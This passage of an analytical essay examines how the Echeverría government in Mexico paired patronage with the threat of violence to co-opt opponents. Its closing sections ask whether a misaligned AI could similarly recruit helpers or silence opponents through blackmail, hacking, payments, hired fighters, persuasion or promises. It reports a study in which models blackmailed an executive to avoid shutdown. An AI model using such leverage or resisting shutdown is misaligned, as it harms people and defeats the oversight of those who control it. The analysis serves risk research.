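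Protest movements also lose momentum over time. Loaeza notes that student protests in other countries in the late 1960s generally had limited political effects and did not spread beyond the universities for long. Comparing Mexico with countries whose governments neither shot student protesters nor hired them in large numbers would give some idea of how fast a movement fades by itself. Without that comparison, Echeverría may get credit for a decline that would have happened under any president.

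The best evidence on patronage would come from tracking individual activists. Researchers could match activists named in the police files for 1968 to 1971 with federal payrolls and check whether they stopped organising before or after they got a job. They would also need to follow activists who turned down offers or never received any. If those people dropped out of politics at the same rate as those who took jobs, the jobs made little difference. Sixteen famous leaders, three of whom took federal posts under Echeverría, are far too few to settle this.

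One could measure fear by comparing universities where students had disappeared or died with others that had received similar funding but seen less violence. The government seems to have thought it needed fear. According to Walker, one of its intelligence agencies grew from about 120 agents and a few informants in 1965 to 3,000 agents and 10,000 informants by 1981.

If government money was the main thing keeping students quiet, they should have become restless when it ran short in the crisis of 1976. They did turn out for the university unions in 1977, but Alvarez Mendiola found only scattered groups and failed attempts to rebuild a student movement through 1979. That counts against patronage as the main explanation, but the test is a rough one because the shortage was brief. The economy recovered for a time under López Portillo, and newly discovered oil soon gave the government more to hand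 out.

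## How far did patronage depend on the threat of violence?

People who fear punishment will accept smaller benefits to stop opposing a government than people who don't. The difference can be calculated from a simple condition.

Suppose an opponent gets something worth v from carrying on, such as the hope of changing the government or the respect of friends. The government offers a benefit worth b for stopping. Punishment would cost the opponent L, and the opponent thinks the chance of it is p after refusing the offer and q after accepting. Refusing is then worth v − pL and accepting is worth b − qL, so the opponent accepts if

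b ≥ v − (p − q)L

The right-hand side is the smallest offer that will work, and the government's threats reduce it by (p − q)L. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | v | L | p | q | Smallest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government punishes only those who refuse | 100 | 300 | 0.2 | 0 | 40 |
| It punishes nobody | 100 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| It punishes those who refuse, but the violence makes opponents angrier | 150 | 300 | 0.2 | 0 | 90 |
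| It punishes people equally whether they accept or refuse | 100 | 300 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Those who refuse usually lose their jobs instead | 100 | 75 | 0.8 | 0 | 40 |
| It punishes those who refuse twice as often | 100 | 300 | 0.4 | 0 | None (−20) |

With a budget of 10,000, the government can win over 100 people at a price of 100 each, or 250 if threats lower the price to 40. If the threats also cause anger that raises v from 100 to 150, the price is 90 and the government wins over 111 people, only 11 more than without threats. If anger raised v by more than 60, the government would win over more people by threatening nobody.

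The threat of violence also fails to make people settle for smaller benefits when accepting them brings no protection. The villagers above Atoyac were roughly in this position, since taking a coffee loan does not seem to have protected anyone at army checkpoints.

Both probabilities are the opponent's own estimates, so a government that people remember firing into a crowd can co-opt opponents with smaller rewards for years without firing again.

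Punishment does not have to be violent. *The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski 2013), a synthesis of theories about why dictatorships last, classifies denying people jobs or education as low-intensity repression, along with surveillance and harassment. As Echeverría's government hired more people, exclusion from public employment must have become a harsher punishment for graduates.

Some people are also harder to co-opt. Platteau and Sekeris, who model how rulers deal with rival elites, assume that rivals attached to a revolutionary doctrine, a religion or an ethnic identity care less about material offers. Someone like this might have a v of 500, which would make the price 440 even under threat. Many members of the 23 September League were probably in this group.

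### Theories and tests

*The Politics of Co-optation* (Bertocchi and Spagat 2001) presents a formal model with a similar condition. A ruling group faces another group that may overthrow it, and the chance of an upheaval rises with the number of opponents who have not been bought off. If the upheaval succeeds, the opponents divide whatever wealth it has not destroyed. Anyone who takes the rulers' offer gives up a share of that wealth, so people accept only if the payment, multiplied by the chance that the rulers survive, is worth at least their expected share.

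The rulers in this model threaten people with poverty rather than prison. They tax away all of the other group's income and use some of it to pay the people they want to win over. Those who get no offer are left with nothing unless the upheaval succeeds.

In the paper's numerical example, the rulers are a quarter of the population and an upheaval would destroy half the country's wealth. By its formulas, the rulers would then buy off half the population, paying each of them slightly more than the average income. This would cut the chance of an upheaval from about 81 per cent to 35 per cent. The remaining quarter would get nothing, although at the start they were no different from the people who were paid.

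If opponents are stronger, rulers buy off fewer of them and pay each one more. If opponents can all agree to refuse together, rulers have to buy off everyone or no one. Rulers therefore do best by recruiting evenly from many separate groups. This fits the Mexican government's preference for small student groups and helps explain why officials disliked the CNH's demand for public dialogue.

Part of Bertocchi and Spagat's model fits Mexico badly. They conclude that nobody will be partly co-opted, because each person does best by choosing one side completely. But Félix Hernández Gamundi drew a public salary while helping to edit a magazine critical of the government. Bertocchi and Spagat also did not test the model statistically, and only compared it loosely with the sale of state property in post-communist countries.

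In Gandhi and Przeworski's model (*Cooperation, Cooptation, and Rebellion Under Dictatorships*, 2006), a dictator can change policy or share out money and privileges, and offers more of both when rebellion is more likely. They tested the part about policy statistically on all dictatorships that existed between 1946 and 1996, assuming that a dictator needs parties and a legislature to make such concessions, so their test provides little evidence about jobs. *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps*, a study of land reform in the Mexican states from 1917 to 1992, comes closer to patronage. It finds that the government gave out more land in election years and where rural unrest threatened.

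Both studies suggest that governments pay more when opponents are more dangerous, as the simple condition implies. Neither shows that the recipients would have refused the same offers from a government that could not hurt them.

Patronage and violence may also increase together. *A Dictator's Toolkit* (Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, 2014) found that dictators who co-opt people through parties and a legislature use less censorship but more torture and political imprisonment. They argue that these institutions draw opponents into the open, where the police can identify and watch them. The dictator then has less need to restrict everyone, but more reason to fear rivals who use their new positions to build a following.

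Echeverría's Mexico also combined freer criticism with more torture. But the explanation fits less well there, because the security forces mainly tortured guerrillas and their suspected helpers, not rivals who had gained positions inside the regime. If insiders did face a serious risk of torture, q would be well above zero, and the government would have to pay them more.

Gerschewski thinks that dictatorships last by combining repression and co-optation with legitimation, meaning gaining the population's support or at least its tolerance. He applies the term co-optation only to elites and counts benefits for the wider population as legitimation. On this view, Echeverría's new university places reduced v a little for a great many people rather than winning over particular individuals.

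Gerschewski expects dictatorships to settle into one of two stable combinations. Some rely on a strong ideology and heavy repression. Others rely on economic performance, patronage and milder repression, and try to keep people out of politics. The PRI mostly resembled the second type, but the disappearances of the 1970s fit it poorly, since he suspects that severe violence is incompatible with support based on performance. The government may have combined the two by hiding the violence, so that the wider public could go on judging it by schools and wages. But hidden violence can frighten only the people who hear of it, mostly families, comrades and neighbours.

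There is some evidence that opposition parties under dictatorships mobilise less when the government gives them political appointments. Buckles found this in *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*, a dissertation that uses records of conflicts between parties and governments. But these governments also had police and soldiers. Bove, Platteau and Sekeris point out in *Political repression in autocratic regimes* that a dictatorship can keep the peace for a long time by balancing repression and co-optation, then turn violent as soon as someone attempts a revolution or a coup. A quiet period is therefore poor evidence that benefits alone kept people quiet.

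Mexico's history gives more detailed evidence, though from only one country. A government can use force to support patronage by threatening people who refuse it, shutting out other patrons and parties, raising the money for it, and making both sides keep the bargain.

### Threatening people who refused

Marching was dangerous. The DFS reported more than a thousand detentions at Tlatelolco, where estimates of the crowd range from 5,000 to more than 15,000, so the chance of arrest was somewhere between one in fifteen and one in five. Based on the 44 documented deaths, the chance of being killed was below one in a hundred. Many other marches were not attacked, so the usual risk of marching was much lower.

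Turning down a job was much safer than marching. Most of the best-known leaders of 1968 kept opposing the government openly for years after their release, and many taught at public universities. For a graduate choosing between a ministry and a lecturer's post, p was therefore small, and the government probably had to pay close to the full price for the people it hired.

The threat mattered more to students who were choosing between marching and staying at home. A student who was frightened enough would stop marching without any offer, as in the last row of the table. Fear could explain why so many students who received nothing from Echeverría went quiet, although fatigue and graduation may explain it just as well.

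The same violence made other people harder to win over. *10 de junio de 1971*, an account posted by the National Security Archive, argues that the student movement survived Tlatelolco and regrouped school by school once the shock had passed. The attack of June 1971, as INEHRM also notes, drove some young people into armed groups. The government also lost Octavio Paz, who was already its ambassador, because of the violence of 1968, and had to court him again.

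Research elsewhere has not settled whether repression usually increases or reduces dissent. Gerschewski cites studies that find each result, and others that find it makes no difference. In *Voting for Autocracy*, a study of how the PRI kept and lost power, Magaloni writes that repression often backfires by pushing the opposition into insurgency.

Mexico's armed groups stayed small. More students probably stayed home out of fear than took up arms out of anger, but this comparison leaves out people who were angry and did nothing about it. The heckling of Echeverría at UNAM in 1975 suggests there were many of them. The government would have had to offer them a lot to recruit them, even though they had stopped marching.

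### Hints of another Tlatelolco

Rousseau writes that Echeverría held back student protest with indirect threats of a new Tlatelolco. If so, he openly used the massacre to make his offers more attractive. But she cites no speech, witness or document for this, and she mentions it in only one sentence, in a passage about how he used the June 1971 attack to remove his rivals.

Most recorded threats to students date from 1968, under Díaz Ordaz. They include the mayor's warning that he would "impose order again" and the hints that the government might close the universities. The closest equivalent from Echeverría's presidency is his alleged private remark, reported by Alfonso Martínez Domínguez, about teaching students a lesson. An indirect threat might not leave a written record, so Rousseau may be right, but her claim is unproven.

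Echeverría may not have needed to make explicit threats. Rousseau quotes J. Revel Mouroz, who thought Echeverría's record at Gobernación during the railway strike of 1959 and the student movement of 1968 reassured party officials and looked like a threat to the left. The Halcones then attacked the first large march of his presidency. After that, students had good reason to expect violence even when he talked about dialogue.

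In public he condemned the attack rather than using it as a threat. If the State Department's analysts were right that he was playing a double game, one advantage was that students who believed he was responsible had reason to be afraid, while writers who believed he was innocent could support him with a clear conscience.

Some of those writers issued their own warning with the slogan "Echeverría or fascism". Carlos Fuentes had already expressed fear of a "fascist" dictatorship in his 1971 book *Tiempo mexicano*, according to Letras Libres (2016).

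This was also a threat of violence, but from a future military regime. People who believed it had reason to support the president for their own safety, whatever their other motives, and he benefited without threatening anyone. There is no evidence that Echeverría suggested the slogan, and it had no effect on people like Gabriel Zaid, who blamed the president himself. By November 1976 the rumours had turned against Echeverría. López Portillo recalled in his memoirs that people were predicting a coup and a freeze on bank accounts, and that some expected Echeverría to stage the coup himself to stay in power.

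### Shutting out other patrons and parties

Patronage is more attractive when nobody else is offering it. According to Magaloni, the PRI won elections by huge margins partly to convince ambitious politicians that there was no other way to succeed. She does not think this depended mainly on violence. She calls regimes like the PRI's a more benign form of dictatorship, though not one free of repression, and argues that fraud made little difference to most results before 1982.

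Force only partly explains why the PRI had little competition when Echeverría ran for president in 1970. He won 85.9 per cent of the vote, and Efraín González Morfín of the conservative National Action Party (PAN) won the rest. Rousseau notes that the opposition had lost most of its leaders. Repression after Tlatelolco had broken up the left-wing groups, which told their supporters to abstain. But the popular former head of the PAN had died in December 1969, and the founder of the Popular Socialist Party had died a year earlier. Carlos Madrazo, the former PRI chief, had died in an air crash in June 1969 before he could launch a new democratic front.

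The law also did much to limit opposition. In the 1976 presidential election, the PRI's only serious opponent was the candidate of the Communist Party, which was illegal. Two small parties, which Rousseau calls satellites, again endorsed the PRI's candidate. Magaloni argues that a regime gains by admitting some opponents to the legislature, because some parties then do better as a loyal opposition and those who want to rebel have to do it alone.

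The clearest evidence that the PRI could punish people without violence comes from its treatment of towns. *Tragic Brilliance* (Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast, 2003) models a national government that withholds money from places that elect the opposition, and reports that evidence from Mexican municipalities supports the model. An article published by the Hoover Institution explains how this worked. Local governments received on average 80 per cent of their funds from higher levels of government, which the PRI controlled. Voters in a town that preferred the opposition had to choose between an opposition mayor without money and a PRI mayor with it. If most towns had defected together, they could have changed the national government, but no town's voters wanted to go first.

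In terms of the condition, the towns had a large L and a p close to one, so nobody needed to be hurt. The arrangement broke down after the debt crisis of the 1980s left the PRI with less to give and trade with the United States gave some towns a better alternative. The opposition's share of municipal victories rose from about 3 per cent in the early 1980s to about 20 per cent after 1995 and later 40 per cent. Richer towns with more international trade were the most likely to defect.

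This research is about voters, not student activists, and it takes the PRI's control of the national government as given. That control rested partly on force and fraud. The government had jailed the leaders of the independent railway union in 1959, and Magaloni has no doubt that the party committed fraud in the 1988 presidential election. Albertus, Fenner and Slater go further in their theory of "coercive distribution", which covers land reform and other large programmes. They argue that authoritarian governments use benefits to weaken rival elites and make the population dependent on the regime. According to *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps*, Mexican land reform made peasants dependent because the government gave them communal land with restricted property rights, so they needed the regime to make a living.

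Graduates had more alternatives than peasants. Private investors still made more than half of all investment in Mexico, so an engineer could work for a private company. UNAM employed many of the government's critics, and Levy found that the government could not easily cut the university's funding because it feared disorder. But anyone who wanted to run a ministry had to join the government. The people most dependent on Echeverría's goodwill were therefore those who most wanted power, and their dependence came more from the party's monopoly on power than from anything the police did to them.

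### Paying for the offers

The rulers in Bertocchi and Spagat's model can tax their opponents as much as they like, but Echeverría could not. Business opposition defeated his attempt to reform taxes in 1972. According to Rousseau, public spending, including the running costs and investments of state companies, rose by 116.5 per cent during his term, while national output rose by 51 per cent. Echeverría could send the Halcones to attack students, but he made no comparable attempt to frighten the people who had most of the money.

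Business owners had effective threats of their own. They set up a national coordinating council in May 1975, went on strike in 1976, spread rumours against the government and moved money abroad. Rousseau thinks capital flight and the drop in private investment hastened the 1976 devaluation. The government also had to sign a letter of intent with the International Monetary Fund.

Foreign loans paid for much of the increase in spending under Echeverría, so repression did not directly fund patronage. The state's ordinary legal powers did matter, since banks lend to governments because they can tax. A government without courts, police or tax offices would have had very little to give away, but the Mexican state had these long before the dirty war.

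Force and patronage also competed for money. The Education Ministry official who weighed university spending against army spending thought of the two as substitutes. That can be true, since a government that keeps people content needs fewer soldiers. The simple condition can also hold, since a government with a believable threat can make smaller offers. Gerschewski argues in *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* that most dictatorships lack the resources to win over the people, repress the opposition and co-opt rivals all at once. Echeverría tried to do all three and left his successor a large debt.

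### Keeping the bargain

The simple condition assumes that both sides keep their promises, but a ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed, and a recruit may take the money and keep opposing him. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* that sharing power under a dictatorship is harder than theories of simple payoffs assume. The PRI controlled access to posts and people expected it to last, which in her account makes a party's offers credible.

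Violence does not help make the promise of patronage believable, and may make it less so, because a president who can have people beaten without consequences can do the same to those who have accepted his terms. The party's habit of giving out offices every six years was a better guarantee.

Echeverría's own recruits had a weaker bargain because they depended on him alone. According to Rousseau, they were cut off from both the old politicians and the financial officials. Their bargain could last one presidential term at most.

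The government also had trouble keeping the loyalty of people it had employed. Eduardo Valle left his government post and returned to left-wing party work, and Paz criticised the government after a career on its payroll.

Benefits that the government could not take back won it especially little cooperation. Students marched in June 1971 even though the government had already given way in Monterrey, and UNAM students threw stones at the president who had enlarged their university. A salary was more useful because officials could stop paying it, and the hope of a post was still more useful because the government had not yet paid anything.

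Recruits also had a reason to stay loyal that did not involve the police. Bertocchi and Spagat assume that everyone can identify those who accept an offer, and that the remaining opponents will not share anything with them later. Something like this happened in Mexico, where the other leaders turned against Sócrates Campos Lemus, and students turned against writers who supported the president. The opposition's anger made it hard for such people to go back, which helped the government keep them. That anger must also have put off others who were thinking of accepting.

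### Buying off opponents in Russia

Russia in the 1990s is a useful comparison because the government bought off powerful opponents with little use of threats. Boris Yeltsin's reformers wanted to replace central planning with a market, but ministries, factory managers, workers and regional governments could all obstruct them. According to Bertocchi and Spagat, the reformers concluded that any programme that left these groups out would fail, so they designed the sale of state property to give these groups most of it.

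The economists Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Treisman, whom Bertocchi and Spagat quote, write that a government can deal with people who can block a reform either by taking away the source of their power or by persuading them not to use it. Yeltsin's government was too weak to take the factories away from the managers, so it had little to threaten them with. In the simple condition, p was close to q and the price was close to v.

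Russia paid a very high price for the support of insiders. They received companies, and some became among the richest people in the country, while Mexico's recruits received salaries. Poland and Hungary, where more people supported reform, gave smaller benefits to many more people. The Russian insiders then supported Yeltsin's re-election in 1996. They had a strong reason to, since a Communist government might have taken their property back. They could expect to keep their companies as long as the reformers won, whereas Echeverría's officials stood to lose their posts when his term ended even if they had been loyal.

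Threats do not explain the whole difference in price. Russian managers already controlled factories, whereas Mexican students controlled nothing comparable, so the managers' v would have been higher under any government. Corruption must also have added to what the managers received, and Bertocchi and Spagat call the process highly corrupt. Their view that there was arguably no other feasible way relies on Shleifer and Treisman. Shleifer had reason to defend the privatisation because he had advised the Russian government on it.

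Yeltsin also used violence, sending tanks in October 1993 against a parliament that was resisting him. He was attacking rival politicians, not the managers who were acquiring the factories, but the attack may have made others more cautious about opposing him. The new owners also needed courts and police to protect what they had received. The reformers could give away so much only because they had inherited almost the whole economy from the Soviet state, which had taken much of it by force.

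## Could an AI win over opponents without police or soldiers?

Boris Yeltsin's reformers could pay for factory managers' support because they had inherited a state. An AI system acting on its own would have no courts, tax offices or troops. Several writers on AI risk still think a *misaligned* AI, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could gain human helpers. In their scenarios, the AI pays people, persuades or tricks them into helping, blackmails them, or promises to treat them well once it is in charge. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, AI safety activists have often warned that a program without a body could do physical harm by paying people to work for it.

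Most of these scenarios involve recruiting helpers, which is easier than quieting opponents because a single willing person can rent a server or sign a lease, while a movement goes quiet only when most of its members stop taking part.

The answer also depends on whether the AI has access to a state's police and soldiers. An AI serving a ruler could rely on the ruler's forces. Governments might also hand over their offices, courts and security forces bit by bit, until AI systems ran much of the state. Only an AI acting alone, against the wishes of its developers and every government, would have to do without force. It would need other ways to do what force did for the PRI: threaten people who refused its offers, keep other patrons out, help raise money and hold both sides to the bargain.

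### Blackmail and cyberattacks

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI models would use blackmail. It gave 16 models from several developers control of email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and meant to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

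These rates do not predict how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. They knew of no such case outside their tests. When nobody threatened to replace the model and its goals did not clash with the company's, blackmail almost never happened. Explicit instructions against such behaviour cut Claude's rate from 96 to 37 per cent. The models are also more than a year old. The tests are good evidence that a model can come up with a threat nobody suggested to it. They don't show whether the threat would have worked, because the executive was fictional.

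Blackmail is a poor substitute for selective repression in one respect, because the blackmailer still knows the secret after people give in. They may therefore fear exposure almost as much as people who refuse. Suppose exposure would do someone 100 units of harm, on the same invented scale as before, and they think refusing carries a 60 per cent chance of it. If giving in made them safe, the threat would reduce the reward needed to win their cooperation by 60. If they still expected a 40 per cent chance of exposure afterwards, it would reduce the reward by only 20. Blackmail also works only on people with something to hide, and they can go to the police. Going to the police was little use to the students whom the Halcones beat in 1971, because the police stood by during the attack.

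In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported results from hacking tests on a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and securing. Unlike an earlier test network, this one had no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of 168 dollars (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The model before it, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

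The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company with a security team would be harder to break into. Even so, the institute thought the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached its "Critical" level. OpenAI defines this partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

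Breaking into a network is not enough to make people give up their opposition. An attack that shuts down a hospital or a ministry hurts everyone who depends on it, including those who have accepted the attacker's terms, so nobody gains by accepting. Hacking would be more useful for stealing secrets or money, or for locking particular people out of their accounts. Losing a bank account is a much milder punishment than prison, but if it nearly always followed a refusal, it could be as effective at getting opponents to accept a smaller offer. An AI acting alone could not hold anyone in custody, and its victims could usually get help from a bank, an employer or a court.

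### Control of income and services

When towns elected the opposition, the PRI punished them by withholding money, without needing to use violence. An AI could in principle do something similar to people who depended on it for work, credit or advice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies to leave more decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers to AI systems, and individuals to rely on these systems as coworkers, advisers and companions.

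But an AI acting alone would keep this power only until the company that delegated it noticed the misuse. If a bank found its software refusing loans to the software's critics, it could replace the software, and customers could go to another bank in the meantime. Mexican towns had no second national government to turn to. An AI could shut out other patrons as the PRI did only if its rivals were unable to serve the same people, and at present several companies in more than one country sell competing models.

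People can also become attached to a service without any threat. Someone who talked to the same AI adviser every day might not want to lose it, and would then have a reason to avoid quarrelling with it. A government salary kept graduates quiet in a similar way. But the adviser's owner can change or withdraw it at any time, so the owner would gain at least as much influence over the user as the AI would.

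### Paying people

An AI has no power to tax, but it might get money to hand out by earning it, stealing it or persuading people to give it. Spending the money has become easier. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened, where AI *agents*, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can hire people for jobs in the physical world. Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

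Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 job advertisements publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine, or 33 per cent, came through channels meant for software. Some accounts posted far faster than a person normally would, including one that advertised 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. The median pay was 25 dollars per worker. Most of the jobs were harmless, but some asked people to open accounts in bulk or to impersonate someone in job interviews. Another series had workers telephone a public library and send the answers directly to a computer program.

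The study cannot establish how many of these employers were AIs acting on their own initiative. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that people can use the software channels too. Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* doubted that agents had thought up the jobs. It found that one of the most popular, holding up a sign to promote an AI company, was a competition in which only three entrants would get anything.

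Workers could not tell who was hiring them either. The site labelled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 advertisements, including all 99 that came through software channels. Employers received tens of thousands of applications but filled less than 3 per cent of the 12,049 places, though the paper gives two different figures for the share. One of the two researchers applied for a job that required following an Instagram page, followed it, sent proof and was never paid.

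Someone who delivers beer for an AI is paid for an errand, and nobody on the site was paying for lasting loyalty or silence, as a patron does. The jobs show that an AI with money can hire people for errands, and the number of applicants suggests that it would not have to pay much. They are very weak evidence of what it would cost to get an opponent to stop opposing it.

### Hiring fighters

The Mexico City government used patronage to recruit a violent force, the Halcones, offering wages to former soldiers and careers to students. An AI might try to recruit a force the same way. At 60 pesos a day, year-round, 800 men would have cost about 1.4 million dollars a year and 3,000 men about 5.3 million, in dollars of the time. Many private companies could have afforded that.

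But wages paid for only part of what made the Halcones effective. They also hid on official payrolls, riot police stood aside for them, and the attorney general never produced his report. These advantages came from the government, so no one could have gotten them just by hiring the men.

The men who turned to robbery after the group broke up still had the same skills and probably some of the same friends, but without official protection they were an ordinary gang, and the police arrested them. Fighters hired by an AI, or by a person acting for it, would also start without official protection. They could frighten individuals for a time, as criminals do, but they could not attack a march in front of hundreds of policemen without being arrested.

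An AI would therefore need a friendly government, or at least officials willing to look away, before hired fighters could do for it what the Halcones did for Mexico's government. It might win such allies by being useful to them. But an allied government would lend its police for its own reasons and could withdraw them, so the AI would depend on that government much as Echeverría's young ministers depended on him.

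### Persuasion

An AI might also persuade people that they would gain less by opposing it, so that a smaller offer would satisfy them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model or a person arguing for it. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

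The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The advantage seems to come from how much text the models produced. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

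In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

These effects faded. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. An AI could easily repeat its arguments, but people would have to keep listening, and the researchers had paid these participants to take part.

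Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign with their name and email address. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause.

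Persuasion of this kind looks better suited to mobilising helpers than to winning over enemies, but to quiet opponents an AI needs only their inaction. Neither set of trials measured inaction, though people who started out opposed changed their views considerably. A more serious limit is that the participants had little at stake. None had been imprisoned for the opinion in question, unlike the activists who spent two years in Lecumberri. Echeverría held dialogues with students, yet in 1975 an audience heckled him over the shootings and some students then threw stones at him. An AI without such a past would have an easier time, at least until it did something people resented.

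### Why anyone would trust an AI's promise

An AI acting alone would start with little to give, so most of what it could offer would have to be promises. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a bargain in which people let an AI become far more capable than themselves in return for a share of what it gains. They think the AI would break the bargain. It probably would not value promises for their own sake, because the human sense of honour comes from a particular evolutionary history, and nobody could punish it once it was powerful enough.

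Even an AI that meant to keep its promise could not prove it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare accepting such a promise to buying a used car. A working car is worth 10,000 dollars to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants 8,000. Buying makes sense only if the car has more than an 80 per cent chance of working, and a buyer who cannot inspect engines cannot judge that chance. Programs that can read each other's code can do better. The institute where the two men work wrote some that cooperate only when they can prove that the other program will too, but people cannot read an AI in that way.

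An AI has to offer people more if they doubt that it will pay. If someone faces no threats and would cooperate for 100, but thinks there is only a one in four chance of being paid, the AI has to promise 400. Paying in advance removes the doubt but leaves the AI with no hold on the recipient. The Mexican government had this problem with university places. Small regular payments, such as a salary, avoid both problems because each side loses something if it stops. No court has to enforce the arrangement as long as both sides expect it to continue.

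Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about an AI that no longer needs anyone. An AI that still needed helpers would have a practical reason to pay them, just as the PRI had reason to reward each group of recruits because it would need another group six years later. A promise to pay next week would then be fairly believable. A promise to treat people well after the AI had taken power would be the least believable, because by then the AI would have nothing to gain from keeping it.

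A later version of an AI may also not keep an earlier version's promises. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that weaker AIs may keep their deals, but think a later, more capable version should count as a different person, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at four. Echeverría's recruits found that his favour ended with his term, and developers now replace their models far more often than Mexico replaced its presidents.

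A disappointed helper also couldn't take the AI to court. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI employer as a person. The helper might be able to sue the owner or the website, but if the AI were acting against its owner's wishes, the owner would deny having promised anything. A human partner or a company could sign contracts for the AI, but the AI would then have to trust that partner.

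Trust is also a problem for the AI, and much of the research on such deals addresses it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that people should be able to make believable promises to misaligned AIs in exchange for their help, but that AIs are badly placed to check these promises because humans have so much control over the AIs. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds two obstacles. The two sides may not want enough from each other to make a deal worthwhile, and the AI may harm the people who deal with it.

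An AI might gain people's trust even if it could not earn it, because people sometimes accept promises they have no good reason to believe. Students kept writing to Echeverría, though the files record no decision on any of their 80 requests. In the persuasion trials, participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

### An AI that serves a ruler or runs the state

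A ruler already has courts, taxes and troops, and AI would make them more effective. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to use the technology to seize power, even in established democracies. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants. According to the paper, the danger comes from AI workers loyal to one leader, loyalties secretly built into AI systems, and a few people having sole access to the strongest systems.

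An AI ruling without police or soldiers could probably spend less than Echeverría did to win people over. Selective repression depends on knowing who has refused, and one of Mexico's intelligence agencies employed thousands of agents and informants to find out. If AI systems could do this work better, people who accepted the ruler's terms would feel safer and people who refused would expect punishment, so the ruler could offer less. It would also not need to buy the loyalty of men like the Halcones.

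The ruler might then stop making offers at all. Echeverría gave jobs to graduates partly because the expanding state had work for them. A ruler whose offices ran on AI would need fewer graduates, and a strike by those he employed would do less damage.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how such a change could happen without a coup. In their view, states look after their citizens mainly because they depend on them to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and interpret and apply the law. If AI systems took over most of this work, states would have less reason to look after their citizens, even though nobody had planned it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can give their people less attention. An AI running such a state would control the police, so it would not need to win people over without them.

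Mexico's record gives this argument mixed support. Kulveit and colleagues expect human soldiers and police to sometimes refuse orders, but on 2 October 1968 soldiers fired into the plaza, and in June 1971 police watched while the Halcones attacked. Human involvement did make the violence harder to hide, because men from the Halcones gave statements and soldiers' papers reached the press. The state's dependence on citizens is easier to see in the universities, where the government gave up on charging fees at UNAM because it feared disorder. Students would have had much less leverage if the state had had no reason to fear them and no use for them.

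*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines *Gradual Disempowerment* alongside a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is questionable if AI is also eroding the economic and political systems that pay for its development, because a country whose institutions were failing might stop building data centres. The objection is more about how far the process would go than whether it could start, since a government can automate its tax office or its police with much weaker systems than the ones these scenarios end with.

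### Where the comparison with Mexico fails

The Mexican government was stronger than its opponents, but an AI acting alone would probably be weaker than its own. Students could embarrass Díaz Ordaz, but an AI's opponents might be able to switch it off. The people an AI would most need to win over include the company running it and governments with police, and they could also punish anyone who helped it. Suppose a helper faces a 20 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to losing 300, and the AI can do nothing to people who refuse. The smallest acceptable offer then rises from 100 to 160. If the Mexican government threatened those who refused with the same chance of the same punishment, it would need to offer only 40.

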